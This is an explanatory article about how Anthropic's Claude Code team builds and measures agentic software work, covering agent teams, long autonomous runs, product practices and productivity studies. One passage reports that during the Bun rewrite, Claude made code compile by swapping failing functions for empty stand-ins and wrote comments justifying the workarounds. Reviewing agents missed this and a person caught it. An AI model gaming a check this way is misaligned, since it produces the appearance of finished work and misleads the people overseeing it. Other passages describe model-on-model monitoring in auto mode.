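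Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, though their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results. If the pattern holds, a team is less useful for an ordinary bug fix as models get stronger. A migration is more like the financial analysis because it divides into separate pieces. Shipper described another such task, in which subagents look up how three of Every's products already handle memory before the company builds it into a fourth.

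Adding agents also increases total token use, even when each agent uses fewer tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications together, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, both the average and the total rose. Eight is close to the guests' ten at a time, but that figure minimizes tokens per agent and doesn't measure the quality of the finished application.

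### Longer runs

Cherny told Shipper that Anthropic times how long each new model can work on its own. For these tests, the model runs in an isolated container without permission checks, and the harness condenses the conversation when the context window fills. The latest model had run for about 30 hours, and he expected the next one to run for days.

By August 2026, according to Huxiu, Cherny had said in his Startup School talk that Opus 5 in auto mode could work for days, weeks or even months without special scaffolding. Notes by an attendee from the law firm Fredrikson confirm that he spoke at the event, but not what he said about Opus 5.

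Huxiu's summary gives two examples, a rewrite in Swift that had been going for more than two weeks, with Claude reporting its progress unprompted, and an 11-day rewrite from Zig to Rust, supposedly driven by a single prompt. The second is almost certainly the Bun rewrite, which Sumner describes very differently. He ran about 50 separate workflows, monitored them for most of the 11 days and repeatedly had Claude change the procedure. He also used Fable 5 rather than Opus 5. The Bun rewrite therefore shows that a supervised group of agents can finish a huge job in 11 days, but not that one agent can do it alone.

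The length of a run is a poor measure of an agent's ability, because a slow or stuck agent also runs for a long time. During the Bun rewrite, for example, a single slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes. It would be more useful to measure how much correct work the agent finishes before someone has to step in.

Some agents now start without a person asking each time. In October 2025, the team had one that started whenever somebody reported a problem with Claude Code, to check whether the report was a duplicate. The guests said always-running agents were "definitely where we want to get to". According to Huxiu, by August 2026 Anthropic had 20 to 30 daily routines that removed unused code, added tests and merged duplicated code.

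### Claudes monitoring Claudes

Cherny also predicted that Claudes would soon be monitoring other Claudes. He didn't know what the right interface would be, because people need to see what is going on and the agents need to communicate efficiently with each other.

The first part has come true. In auto mode, a second model judges the agent's actions, and Sumner's reviewers checked every line the other Claudes wrote. Anthropic's November documentation also describes agent teams, in which Claude starts and supervises several sessions.

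The problem of inspecting subagents' work is only partly solved. Users can follow background sessions from one place, and the command /tasks shows which model each running subagent uses. That may be enough for a dozen agents, but nobody can read what hundreds or thousands are doing. Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny told a conference in June that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning, and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands.

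Sumner read some of the output and, when he found a recurring fault, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. Two reviewing agents were already checking each change, but it took a person to notice that the agents were getting code to compile without doing the work. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

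## How product work changes when building is cheap

Anthropic tries new Claude Code features on its own staff before it releases them. Software companies usually call this dogfooding, but Anthropic calls it antfooding because it nicknames its employees "ants". Wu told Shipper that she thought 70 or 80% of the technical staff used Claude Code every day, and that somebody posted in the team's feedback channel about every five minutes. The team quickly learns whether people like a feature, whether it has bugs and whether to drop it.

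These users are unusual because they work for the company that makes the model, they can ask its developers for help, and some of them use Claude very heavily. A feature they love could still confuse a programmer at a bank.

Cherny counts himself as an average user. He doesn't really know Vim, a text editor popular with experts, and his setup is plain, so he thinks a feature he would use will suit other ordinary engineers. For people whose needs differ, the team makes nearly every part of Claude Code extensible. Users can add their own commands and hooks, or install other people's as plugins.

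Although Cherny's plain setup is typical, the programs he works on are not. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (May 2026), he explained that coding was "solved" only for the kind he does. He works on small, fairly new programs, while some big customers have huge, complicated ones where the model still makes mistakes. The team's own work is a poor way to find those mistakes. Wu told Willison that the team also shows unreleased products to some early customers and wants brutal feedback from them, which should help.

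### Latent demand

Cherny decides what to build mainly by looking for latent demand, a need that people reveal by using a product in ways its makers didn't intend. The makers leave the product open-ended enough for people to "abuse" it, watch what they do, and build for those uses.

Cherny learned this at Meta, where he thought almost every big product had started this way. As he remembered it, about 60% of profile views on Facebook were between people of opposite genders who weren't friends, which suggested a dating service. About 40% of posts in Facebook groups were about buying and selling, which suggested Marketplace.

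The Marketplace figure is better evidence than the 60% figure for profile views. Someone who offers a bicycle in a Facebook group is already trading there, whereas someone who looks at a stranger's profile may only be curious. The 60% may also not be far above chance. If there were as many men as women and people looked at strangers' profiles at random, about half of those views would be between opposite genders. Cherny's wording could mean 60% of views between strangers or 60% of all views, including those between friends, and the second would be more striking.

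Misuse shows that a need exists, but not how many people have it. The people who put up with an awkward workaround probably have the strongest need. An easier product might attract many more people, or the workaround might already have reached nearly everyone who cares.

Hooks let the team partly avoid guessing what to build. Users wanted alerts on Slack, an office chat program. Instead of building those, the team let users run any command they liked, which also served people who had never wanted Slack alerts.

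Cherny's other example was a data scientist who sat near the team. Cherny walked into the office one day and saw Claude Code running on the data scientist's screen. The data scientist had worked out how to use the terminal, although he hadn't really worked that way before, and Cherny described him as "obviously like very technical". Every's article omitted that remark and said he "didn't speak code or work in terminals", which makes him sound like a complete beginner. Wu's marketing colleague, who faced about thirty permission questions, is a better example of a beginner's experience.

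The guests gave stronger evidence of demand outside programming. Anthropic had recently renamed the Claude Code SDK, a kit for building other programs on the same agent, the Claude Agent SDK. One guest said many thousands of companies were already using it, often for purposes such as health assistants or financial analysis. One guest had used Claude Code to rank the world's companies by how many engineers they employ, and one was building a shopping assistant to furnish an empty apartment.

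Anthropic later built Cowork, a version for work other than programming. Cherny told Platformer that the idea came from seeing people use Claude Code for such work, including someone who installed a terminal just to do their tax returns. He also said an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter were among the winners of a recent Claude hackathon. Contest winners show what some non-programmers can do with the tool, but not how many others tried it and gave up.

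### Demos instead of documents

Wu told Willison that two years earlier, a product manager would typically talk to customers, spend six months getting other teams to agree, and write a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. She thought that going from an idea to building it had taken six to twelve months then, and now took perhaps a week.

By October 2025, the Claude Code team had largely replaced such documents with demos, which one of the guests called the team's "currency". Someone with an idea shows colleagues 15 seconds of it working. For the to-do list, Bidasaria built three or four prototypes, and one of the guests then made about 20 more versions in roughly a day. The team built plan mode about three times, throwing out the earlier versions. Cherny and a colleague spent about a week on rival prototypes of the control that became Shift+Tab.

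Prototypes suit this kind of decision because nobody can tell from a document whether a shortcut will feel natural after a week of use. They also expose faults nobody would have thought to write down. For example, the team at first let users turn on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, by asking for it in ordinary words, but typing "don't think" also turned it on.

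A 15-second demo shows a feature at its best, but not how it works in a huge project or when the connection is lost. Someone who makes 20 versions in a day also can't use any of them for long. Anthropic employees can find some of these problems later through antfooding.

People also still have to choose between the versions. One of the guests said the model didn't yet have much product sense, meaning a feel for solving someone's problem in the simplest way and leaving out everything else. In July 2026, Wu still wanted Claude to have better taste in design. It usually built what a detailed specification described, but the spacing might be wrong and the result wasn't "delightful".

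### Too many features

Someone still has to review code that is easy to produce, and much of that code should eventually be deleted. By March 2026, Anthropic was calling code review a bottleneck. Code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and many pull requests got only a quick skim, so the company turned to automated reviewers.

Products also become less coherent when every idea is easy to add. Shipper's example was Cora, his company's email assistant, which answers questions about a user's email, archives messages that don't need a quick reply, sends two summaries a day and has a screen of rules for sorting mail. He wanted to keep all that power but worried that people would look at the screen and have no idea what was going on.

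Cherny and Wu's remedy was to "unship" features, or remove them after release. Their rule is to replace each one with something that serves the same purpose better. For example, the team gave users a key that turns extended thinking on and off, and removed most of the words that used to trigger it.

Cherny had seen two approaches to removing features at Meta. He said Facebook did a terrible job of it. When someone proposed removing the "poke", long-serving employees objected for sentimental reasons, although the data showed that hardly anyone used it. Facebook moved unpopular features to a menu that nobody opened. Instagram was stricter and deleted a feature if fewer than about half of its users used it. The Claude Code team hasn't always been as strict. It kept the trigger word "ultrathink", also for sentimental reasons.

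Instagram's rule of deleting features that fewer than half of users use would suit Claude Code badly. A hook can be essential to one company and irrelevant to most other users. Applying the rule might remove the features that let people reveal latent demand.

The guests also said that nobody wants to tell a colleague to unship their work. A test before release can prevent some of these conversations. Wu told Willison that the company releases a feature only after it reaches a certain number of active users inside Anthropic and enough of them keep using it. Every engineer knows the target, though Wu didn't reveal it. The test should stop features that people try once and abandon. But it measures what Anthropic's staff like, so the objection that they are unusual users still applies.

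The team has also kept trying to remove tools. Shihipar told Willison in July 2026 that the team had replaced its dedicated search tools with Bash, though the fixes listed in August suggest that some versions kept them. Wu thought the file-editing tool could go too, but the team keeps it because new users like the screen where they approve each edit.

### How much more do Anthropic's engineers produce?

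One of the guests told Shipper that Anthropic had roughly doubled in size since January 2025, while productivity per engineer had risen almost 70%. The company measured productivity mainly by counting pull requests. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer per day.

If the number of engineers doubled along with the company, total pull requests rose to about 3.4 times their old level (2 × 1.7), and each engineer would have about 1.7 times as many to review. The rise per engineer is more impressive because it came during rapid hiring, when new people still learning the code would normally lower the average.

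However, one pull request may change a single word while another redesigns a whole program. The count overstates progress if engineers split their work into smaller pieces or need a second pull request to repair the first. It understates progress if each piece gets bigger or better. For example, engineers may discard twenty prototypes on the way to a much better to-do list, which still counts as one pull request.

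The guest who gave the figure said that engineers now make small improvements they would once have skipped. In a survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work done with Claude's help would not have happened otherwise. This extra work is probably worth less on average than the work people would have done anyway. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, figures like Anthropic's describe the volume of output rather than productivity in the strict sense.

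Anthropic's later figures are much higher, but they measure code instead of pull requests. In May 2026, Cherny said in Big Technology's *Claude Code Head Boris Cherny* (2026) that the amount of code written per engineer had grown "something like 250%" since Claude Code's introduction, to about 3.5 times as much, with quality and reliability stable. In a Chinese version of the interview, Huxiu's *Claude Code负责人谈爆发式增长背后的80倍需求与Agent革命* (2026), he contrasts this with Meta, where a large team might work for a year to raise productivity by 1 to 3%. But he was comparing a gain in the amount of code with a gain in productivity.

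A few weeks later, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimated what the eightfold figure means for Anthropic's researchers. In the simplest version, Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only coding. If code output then grows by a factor of *M*, total output grows by a factor of √*M*, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the total output.

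Kwa's best guess is lower, about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The estimate falls to about 2 if AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same job, a rough figure from an early METR trial. These are Kwa's own views, and others at METR disagree.

The assumption about time fits Cherny, who told Platformer that typing code used to take perhaps half his day. By the same formula, 67% more pull requests would mean only about 29% more output. This assumes that pull requests track the amount of code, which they do only loosely.

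### Measurements outside Anthropic

The best evidence from outside Anthropic comes from two sources. METR (2026) has run two trials that randomly determined whether a developer could use AI on a task. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, a similar tool from GitHub.

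| Study | Who took part | Measure | Change with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | Time per task | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Time per task | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Time per task | −4% | −15% to +9% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, January to April 2026 | Early users at Microsoft | Merged pull requests | +24% | +14.5% to +33.7% |

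METR's first trial is out of date, since it tested the tools of February to June 2025 on experienced developers working in their own projects, but it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) summarises the trial as finding that developers thought AI had made them 20% more productive on tasks that took them 19% longer. Anthropic's staff survey, in which people reported a 50% boost, could contain a similar error.

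The second trial suggests a speedup, but both of its ranges include zero effect. METR considers the result very weak evidence and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Others ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record.

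In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data to see whether some tasks or people gained more. The estimated speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. This supports METR's suspicion that the missing tasks matter, though no estimate is close to the tenfold saving in that anecdote.

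The Microsoft study is the most useful for judging Anthropic's claim, because it also counts pull requests. The researchers studied active engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on the engineers' earlier output and the output of colleagues who never used them. The actual number was 24% higher. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025, they found almost no difference, as they should have.

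The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes a study of projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The study found that work sped up for only the first two months, while the code's complexity and the number of automatic warnings kept growing. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed problems of this kind.

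They also compared each engineer's weeks with and without a tool. Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code, and 24.9% more when they used Copilot CLI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft gave Claude Code only to certain divisions and individuals. People may also use an agent most in weeks when they have many easy changes to make, so the tools may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced them.

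The 24% gain is well below 67%, but the two figures have different starting points. Microsoft's engineers already had AI help in their editors, so the study measured what a terminal agent added. Anthropic organises its work around Claude, and its figure has no comparison group, so it includes everything else that changed during the year. The 67% is believable for Anthropic's pull requests, but another company shouldn't expect the same gain from buying Claude Code.

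A better measure would account for the size of each change. Epoch AI has tried this on 7,524 merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. The answers are only estimates, and they don't measure a change's value to users.

### After the terminal

Shipper asked whether people would still mainly use Claude Code in the terminal in one or three years. Cherny predicted that the terminal would not be its final form and that a few more forms would appear within months, or perhaps a year. The team already had extensions for code editors, web and mobile versions, and a way to call Claude from a comment on GitHub, where many programmers keep their code. One of the guests used this every day on the way to work, sometimes while stopped at a red light, and admitted this was probably a bad idea.

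Remote control, a later addition, lets people use a phone or browser to direct a Claude Code session on their own computer. Wu didn't see the need for it, because her own tasks were simpler and she started them from her phone to run on Anthropic's servers. After the release, she was surprised to hear from many users that they plugged in their laptops every night, locked the screen and carried on working from the couch.

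Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in mid-2026, moves the work into Slack. Anyone in a shared channel can give Claude a task, and colleagues can join in. Wu described asking Claude for a first version of a feature, bringing in a designer to adjust it and then passing it to an engineer to finish. A team can also give Claude Tag standing instructions, such as to propose a fix for every bug report in the channel. It also remembers the team's preferences.

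Wu told Willison that by July 2026 an internal version of Claude Tag was landing 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. So Cherny was right, at least at Anthropic, that the terminal wasn't the final form. But 65% of the pull requests may be much less than 65% of the work. Wu said Claude Code was still the best place for the most complex tasks, and bug fixes like those Claude Tag handles are often small.

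In October 2025, one of the guests also hoped that Claude would understand a team's goals and suggest a feature, along with a first version of the code and a list of its assumptions. By June 2026, Cherny was describing something close to this. He told Fortune (2026) that on many mornings he woke up to finished pull requests, with screenshots, for ideas Claude had come up with itself. Claude was beginning to find these ideas in GitHub issues, Twitter and Slack.

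Agents now answer some of the antfooding feedback too. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, reports that Wu once started on a fix that a colleague's Claude had already made. The colleague had scheduled it to check the feedback channel for messages that nobody had answered within 24 hours and propose a change for each. Wu found out when her own Claude noticed that the fix was already in the code.
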